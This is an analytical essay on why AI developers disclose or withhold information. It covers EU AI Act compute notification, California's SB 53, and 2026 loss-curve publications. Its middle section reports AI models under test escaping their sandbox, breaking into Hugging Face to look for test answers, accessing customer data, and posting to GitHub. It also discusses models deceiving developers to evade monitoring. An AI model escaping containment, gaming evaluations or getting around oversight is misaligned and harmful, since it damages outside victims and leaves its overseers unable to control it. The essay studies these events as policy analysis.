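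Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible reason for developers to withhold information about training data. Wan and colleagues point to the copyright cases against AI companies, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A developer that lists its sources may give authors and publishers evidence for a suit. But only IBM disclosed where its licensed data came from, and licensed data carries little risk of a copyright suit. The other developers are more likely to be withholding those sources to protect deals from competitors, or because a licence requires confidentiality.

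When companies don't publish risk results, fear of lawsuits or regulators seems a more likely reason than fear of competitors. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risks could increase a company's liability if the model later harms someone, whereas good capability results help sell it. Some companies may also have published none because they ran few tests.

Companies' announcements to investors show a similar preference for good news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 AI-related filings of the kind that American companies use to announce important events, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model rated 66.6% of the 7,440 filings with enough text as positive, 18.4% as negative and the rest as neutral. The researchers found that the filings rarely mentioned safety.

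This is only weak evidence that companies hide bad news about AI. Companies use these filings to announce deals and partnerships, which are usually good news, and the study doesn't compare them with similar filings on other subjects. Most of the filings came from smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned, so they didn't have to file them.

The transparency index can't show which motive matters most. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that outsiders think used the most compute. Those models face the strongest competitors, but they are also the most likely to be over a regulatory line and to attract lawsuits, so the pattern fits all three explanations. The index also counts only public information, so a developer that told officials everything in private would score no better than one that told them nothing.

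Researchers can't easily tell what this silence costs OpenAI or Anthropic either. Neither company had publicly traded shares when the researchers scored them, so there was no gap between dealers' buying and selling prices to measure.

A rule that made developers publish past compute figures would allow a better test, much like the one Berger and Hann ran on business segments. If the models whose figures had been secret turned out to be unusually efficient, their developers were probably hiding a technical advantage from competitors. If many of the figures were just above a regulatory line, fear of regulators would be a better explanation.

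## The European Union's duty to notify models above 10^25 operations

In the European Union, a company that expects to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model must by law notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The company must give officials its compute figures but does not have to publish them. Developers below the threshold can still choose what to publish about their compute.

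### What crossing the line sets off

Officials presume that a model above 10^25 operations is at least as capable as the most advanced models, which is the test for "systemic risk" in Article 51 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first.

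The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials will apply these articles. They don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It expects a developer to estimate total compute before the main pretraining run begins, because the company must reserve its chips by then. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission even though the model doesn't exist yet. The developer gives the estimate to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it was calculated.

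Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. When a free, open-source model crosses the threshold, its developer also loses an exemption from keeping technical documentation for officials and appointing a representative in the EU.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't establish the exception by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that even good safeguards manage a capable model's risk rather than remove it.

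The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The developer's duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation, and after six months the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a developer crossed the line without notifying the Commission, its duties apply from the moment it crossed.

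### Which operations count

The Commission wants developers to count all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities before release, but the guidelines make several exceptions.

| Use of computing | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the new one starts from | Yes |
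| Generating training data that is open to the public | No |
| Training the large model from which a smaller one is distilled | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's attempts | No |
| Experiments that only taught the engineers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100.

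Suppose a developer plans to use 4,000 chips for 52 days. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, and the developer expects to get half of that. The total would be 0.9 × 10^25 operations. The guidelines also allow the usual shortcut of counting six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, this gives 0.75 × 10^25 for pretraining, which leaves 0.15 × 10^25 for private training data and reinforcement learning.

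A developer may use any method, provided it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The true total for this model could therefore be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10^25. That margin is reasonable for a forecast, but it means a developer can honestly estimate a total below the line and then cross it. If this developer had expected to get 56% of its chips' maximum speed instead of 50%, its estimate would already have been just over. Under the guidelines, a developer doesn't have to prefer the higher of two reasonable estimates, but it should document its assumptions so that an official who asks for them can see whether it chose convenient ones.

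### A model planned at 0.9 × 10^25

A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 0.9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission expects it to keep tracking compute during training and after release, because any training it adds later counts towards the same model.

Halfway through, the engineers propose tripling the reinforcement learning from 0.1 to 0.3 × 10^25, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Their proposal probably doesn't start the two-week notification period, but an approved budget surely does. Between those two points, the Commission asks whether the developer can reasonably foresee that crossing the 10^25 threshold is "reasonably likely". A company that wanted more time could delay the formal decision.

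It could also stay under the line by limiting the reinforcement learning to 0.19 × 10^25 operations, which would keep the total at 0.99 × 10^25 but give a somewhat weaker model. Distillation might avoid weakening the model, since the larger model's training doesn't count toward the total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators account for savings of up to about ten times when developers reuse existing models this way. With a tenfold saving, a distilled model that took 0.9 × 10^25 operations could match one that would have taken 9 × 10^25 from scratch.

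A developer could train a model with less compute and use more for answering instead, but this would be expensive for a model with many users. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute usually takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute for answering. Under the exception for public data, a developer could apparently also publish the training data it generated and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total, but its competitors could then train on that data.

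Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the guidelines came out, and the Commission has since dealt with some of their concerns. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the threshold, and so does training a small model that the developer expands into a larger one. The exception for distillation remains. A practical argument for it is that a developer distilling another company's model often can't find out how much compute that model took.

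The Commission's power to designate models makes these methods less useful than they would be under a law based only on compute. If a distilled model performs as well as the most advanced ones, the Commission can bring it under the same rules. But officials have to notice the model first, which gives its developer a reason to play down its results, though that will be hard for a developer that sells the model on its abilities.

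If the developer goes ahead with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and notifies the Commission, it could reasonably argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, because officials consider how far a model exceeds the line and this one is only slightly over. The developer would have to supply test results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises including the model's design, size and training method.

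This procedure resembles unraveling because officials assume that every model over the threshold is highly capable, which gives developers of weaker models a reason to prove otherwise. Because submissions are confidential, developers also have much less reason to fear revealing information to competitors. But a developer asking for an exemption wants low scores and can get them by testing half-heartedly. Its customers would object to hearing that the model is weak, but they don't see the submission. Officials can compare the submission with the developer's advertising, test the model themselves, or withdraw an exemption that rested on misleading information.

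The developer might instead say nothing and hope that nobody notices. Fines can reach €15 million even where that is more than 3% of a company's turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with an annual turnover of €100 million, a fine of that size would be 15% of turnover. Relative to turnover, the potential fine is largest for small developers, which are also the most likely to escape attention.

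Keeping the model in-house wouldn't necessarily help, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others.

### When another company continues the training

Suppose the developer stays at 0.9 × 10^25 and releases the model's weights, and another company trains the model further. Under the guidelines, the second company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, in this case 0.3 × 10^25. If it uses 0.2 × 10^25, the model's total compute is 1.1 × 10^25, but neither company seems to have a duty to notify. The first company would have had to notify if it had done the extra training itself.

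The two companies couldn't simply arrange this between them, because work done on the first developer's behalf counts as the first developer's own. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the modified model, but it would probably have to discover the model without being told.

The same rule gives developers a reason to share their compute figures with customers. If a customer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for modifying a model below the line falls to a third of 10^23 operations, which in this example is 90 times lower than the limit for a customer who knows the figure. A developer that keeps its compute secret may therefore cause its customers avoidable paperwork. This matters less for models whose size and amount of training data are public, since customers can use those to estimate the compute.

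### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test models, require changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It didn't delay enforcement for general-purpose models, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

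The 10^25 threshold may change. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). As of 27 July 2026, the official text of the EU AI Act still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations.

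Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules on transparency, copyright and safety. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

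A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same legal duties and must explain what other means it uses to meet them. The Commission warns that such a company may get more requests for information and access, because officials will know less about it. Signing can also reduce a fine.

Officials seem to have applied similar reasoning when they sent their first formal requests in August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission hadn't written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, which implies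 that developers of other models received requests too.

This is how a regulator should behave if asking questions takes little effort. Checking the answers takes more work, and the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it about a training run that a company cut short to stay below the notification threshold.

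### What the public learns

The Commission must protect trade secrets in the notifications, arguments and replies it receives. But the act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. It also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, though the list doesn't have to include compute figures.

It is unclear from public reporting whether the Commission has published that list or whether any company's notification is public. The Commission didn't name the companies that received its August requests. Borak described those requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the act, which suggests that it hadn't designated any model by then.

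With a complete list, readers could conclude that any unlisted model on the European market was below the line, or that its developer had won an exemption or broken the law. Without one, the public can't tell how much a developer has told the AI Office.

The developer that stayed at 0.9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to publish its compute figure. Unless its model is open-source, though, Annex XI requires it to record the figure in its technical documentation, which it must give the AI Office on request.

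Confidential notification suits a company that keeps its compute secret because of competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code even though neither disclosed any of the compute items in the 2025 transparency index. This is consistent with that motive, but it is weak evidence because both would have to report models above the threshold whether or not they signed.

The duty to notify is less effective at revealing dangerous capabilities. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would let outsiders see them but leave developers free to make them. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting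 EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

Officials may also know about a model long before they can do much about it. A developer must give notice before training begins, but the act generally exempts testing before release, according to the report that Uuk summarises. So the AI Office could learn that a model will take 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, months before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities.

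## California's 10^26 line and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

California's officials get less notice of large models than the European Union's do, because California's law doesn't require developers to report how much compute they use. The law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer works out for itself whether it is over that line.

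In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI announced the break-in, though the law didn't require it to tell anyone. The case offers some evidence about why developers disclose information voluntarily.

### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the 10^26 line. It has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

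| Duty | Developers over 10^26 operations | Those also over $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and languages | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months |
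| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days of discovery | Same |
| Maximum fine under the act | None | $1 million for each violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The safety framework must explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law lets developers decide what to commit to but can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and explain why it made the change within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

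The duty to report on internal use has a similar weakness. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. But if the developer promised an assessment in its framework, it has violated the framework.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue risks a fine of 0.2% of its revenue for each violation, while the European maximum is at least 3%. The state can also learn what companies leave out, because developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years and can't punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general.

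Outsiders can also compare what a company publishes with what the law requires. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

### What lawmakers took out

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 also became narrower as it moved through the Legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

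Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have taken effect in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would originally have had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but now they send the state confidential summaries.

An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year. If better training methods bring dangerous models below 10^26 operations, the Legislature will have to pass another law to cover them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered, which is sensible because developers don't have to report their compute.

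Lawmakers also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that mattered within seven months of the law taking effect.

### Two announcements, five days apart

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack without help.

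On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how good they were at hacking, and they had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Most accounts mention two models, though KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three.

Many copies of the models took part. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes hundreds of AI agents working together for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number at about 700. It also cites Hugging Face's finding that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but didn't affect other models, datasets or applications that customers use.

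The day before its announcement, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which another unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered California's law.

### Why OpenAI had no duty to report

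The state said the intrusion didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains this better than the suggestion in other accounts that the law leaves out models still in training or testing. Readers could also easily mistake the reporting threshold for the compute threshold.

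The definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require serious harm:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Nobody has reported harm of that kind from the Hugging Face intrusion.

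The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to bring out this deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the law does not expressly exclude that kind of test, although KQED says it does.

It is less clear whether the models deceived OpenAI in the law's sense, and whether they showed a high enough risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have answered no to either question. The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and if it decides not to report the event, officials may never learn of it.

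The law partly covers models in testing. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. But incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the law clearly covers some incidents involving models that a company hasn't released. A model partway through training might not be covered, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

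If none of the models involved had crossed the compute line, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a deadly incident. There is no sign that the state relied on this reasoning. The line could matter for incidents at other companies, because most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were at or below it.

Even if SB 53 had covered the intrusion, the public might not have learned of it from the state. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential incident reports and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymized, combined information from them. KQED points out that California makes a hacked company reveal a data breach, but no law in force requires a company whose AI models did the hacking to disclose it publicly.

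### Why the companies spoke anyway

According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. From then on, OpenAI couldn't credibly claim not to know. In Dye's model, a firm can withhold information because outsiders can't tell whether it has any, but Hugging Face, at least, knew that OpenAI did.

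After Hugging Face's post on 16 July, the public had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI, so people would have inferred little from OpenAI's silence. The greater danger for OpenAI was that Hugging Face, which had records of the attack and good reason to find the culprit, would name it first.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a witness can matter. Suppose a developer loses 10 if it admits an incident and 25 if someone else exposes it. Silence has the lower expected loss only if the chance of exposure is below 40%. With a victim investigating, that chance might be 90%, so the expected loss from silence is 22.5 and the developer admits the incident. If a model escapes and nobody outside the company notices, the chance might be 5%, which reduces the expected loss from silence to 1.25, and the developer says nothing.

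California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The figures fit this pattern, but they don't prove that OpenAI was hiding the worst cases, because it may have considered the undisclosed incidents minor or still been investigating them. They would be stronger evidence of the pattern if most of the 27 had affected outsiders and most of the others hadn't.

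Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents after OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem. KQED observed in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI didn't necessarily mean they had had no similar incidents. Jung and Kwon's point that bad news from outside can prompt silent firms to disclose could explain why Anthropic and Meta came forward. But OpenAI's announcement could also have led them to search their own records and find escapes they had missed. Telling which happened would require knowing when each company first recorded its incident.

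A company probably also risks less by being the second or third to admit something, because by then the problem looks like one that the whole industry shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson used this argument, saying the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

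Reputation may also have played a part. A company that announces its own failure gets some credit for honesty and can influence how people understand what happened. The attorney general complains that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" brought to mind science fiction about rogue AI, when the attack was a foreseeable result of how the company tested its models. The incident also showed how good the models were at hacking, which might impress some customers though it alarmed officials. But OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the incident secret for long, so its disclosure is weak evidence of how much developers value a reputation for openness.

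Legal pressure came too late to explain OpenAI's first announcement, but it may explain some of what the company did later. On 3 August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI promised to give them a technical report and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, and it published a report on 26 August.

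California opened its own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. In early October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was revealing more incidents as the investigations grew.

The state alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, but withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has been open and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the intrusion. No court has decided the dispute yet.

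Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices challenged in the suit.

Other developers might conclude that admitting an incident leads to a lawsuit. That seems mostly wrong in this case, because Hugging Face would probably have exposed OpenAI anyway, and the state also objects to the incidents OpenAI didn't publish. But a developer whose model escaped without affecting anyone else could still decide that it is safer not to disclose the escape.

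### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

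The monitoring requirement would fix a weakness in SB 53. The law's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has less to report. The attorney general alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment.

OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face intrusion, but apparently not a model that reaches the internet and posts to GitHub, or one that disables monitoring inside its developer's own network. The definition therefore mainly covers incidents with an outside victim, who may report them anyway. It is less likely to cover escapes that only the developer knows about, which are the easiest to keep quiet.

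OpenAI's request fits three motives. The company may simply have learned from the incident. It also had a commercial reason to ask, because a rule for everyone would make its competitors disclose similar failures. And by August a stricter law looked likely, so proposing a narrow one might have prevented a broader one, much as firms in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model disclose just enough to prevent a rule.

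Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also wanted mandatory disclosure of AI cyberattacks, according to The Next Web. Victims would benefit from such a rule because they would no longer have to trace an attack without help from the developer responsible.

### The state reviews its law

Wiener became more critical of the law over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought it was strong but didn't consider the work finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

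*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government checks their claims. The report says California still needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The July case shows why, since officials can't check claims about an incident if nobody has to report it.

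On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI, Newsom's office published recommendations from a state review. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy models. It also calls for broader incident reporting and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

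The review would bring back some of what lawmakers removed in 2025, including independent checks. If outsiders tested models during training, they might notice an escape, which would make it harder for the developer to keep it secret. Broader incident reporting would add more if the new definition included escapes that harm nobody outside the company.

California has already passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered state agencies to carry out both laws quickly. The laws could supply the auditors that mandatory checks would need. But the review's larger proposals are still recommendations, and changing SB 53's duties would take new legislation.

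The Department of Technology's first recommendations on which developers the law should cover are due by 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will begin its yearly reports on critical safety incidents the same year. Unless lawmakers change the definition, developers won't have to report events like the Hugging Face intrusion to the office, and those events may be missing from its figures.

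## OpenAI and Anthropic publish training loss and compute figures, November and December 2026

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models four months after admitting its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. When it made that admission, the victim was already looking for the culprit, but nobody outside the company was about to expose the loss figures. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own models' pretraining loss and a rough upper limit on the compute used for most of its 2026 models. No law required either company to publish these figures, so this case is a better test than the intrusion of why developers publish facts they could keep to themselves.

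### From September to December

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his call left open how to measure the pace.

Anthropic proposed some measurements of its own that month and published a snapshot of its internal figures. They covered the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic expected the numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down. Outsiders can learn about a company's priorities from its compute allocation, but they can't work out how much compute it has from a percentage alone. A developer that uses 30% of its chips for training could own 100,000 chips or a million.

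Anthropic was more guarded in early November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted report included Anthropic's loss figures.

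In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) disclosed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 released models and one internal model, even though this helped competitors. He also proposed "common limits", partly based on loss. Developers would commit not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone.

Outsiders quickly compared the two companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures, and said Anthropic should explain why if it thought loss was a poor measure.

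On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind" to Pachocki, and explained why he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. The curve includes unreleased models, and its lowest point represents the most capable system that Anthropic uses internally. The same day Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish added that sharing this was costly, and that since June Anthropic had been proposing a regulatory line at 10^25 operations.

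### What a loss figure measures

To measure loss, a developer gives the model text that it didn't see in training and checks the probability it assigned to each token that came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gave one token a probability of 50% and the next one 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

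OpenAI used text from its own internal code. KIberblick lists some of the results and the abilities Pachocki associates with each level. The third column expresses each loss as a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
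| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects more abilities that would change the field to appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer can forecast that its next model will reach a loss of 0.69, but it can't tell a regulator what the model will be able to do.

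### What the curves give away and what they leave out

OpenAI's figures gave its competitors useful information about how its models had improved. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. Competitors also got a hint about future models, because both companies included models they hadn't released, and researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

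Competitors still can't tell who is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights.

Outsiders also cannot check the figures. Keeping the test text private makes it unlikely that the model saw it in training, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating the measurement. In Milgrom's argument about silence, readers can verify whatever a firm publishes, whereas here they have to trust the company or an evaluator with access to its systems.

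Neither company published the training compute for individual models. Raschka said he would love to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. With that chart, a competitor could tell whether OpenAI's loss fell because the company used more chips or because it found better methods, and a regulator could see which models had crossed a regulatory line. The withheld compute totals would probably have helped competitors more than the published loss figures did.

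Loss also misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
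| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 but could have trained the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

### Has progress really become seven times faster?

Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one.

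The second line covers only about nine months, so it rests on few models. Cotra and colleagues left the internal model out of the fit and discuss what further data would help interpret the change. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its test set contains little text. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the figures correct for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 250 for both, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model has a loss of 1.00 and the second a loss of 1.25. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens and OpenAI didn't adjust for it, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 is due to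 the change of tokenizer, and the later speed-up is smaller than it looks.

The most serious objection is that the figures are accurate but the jump has a more ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

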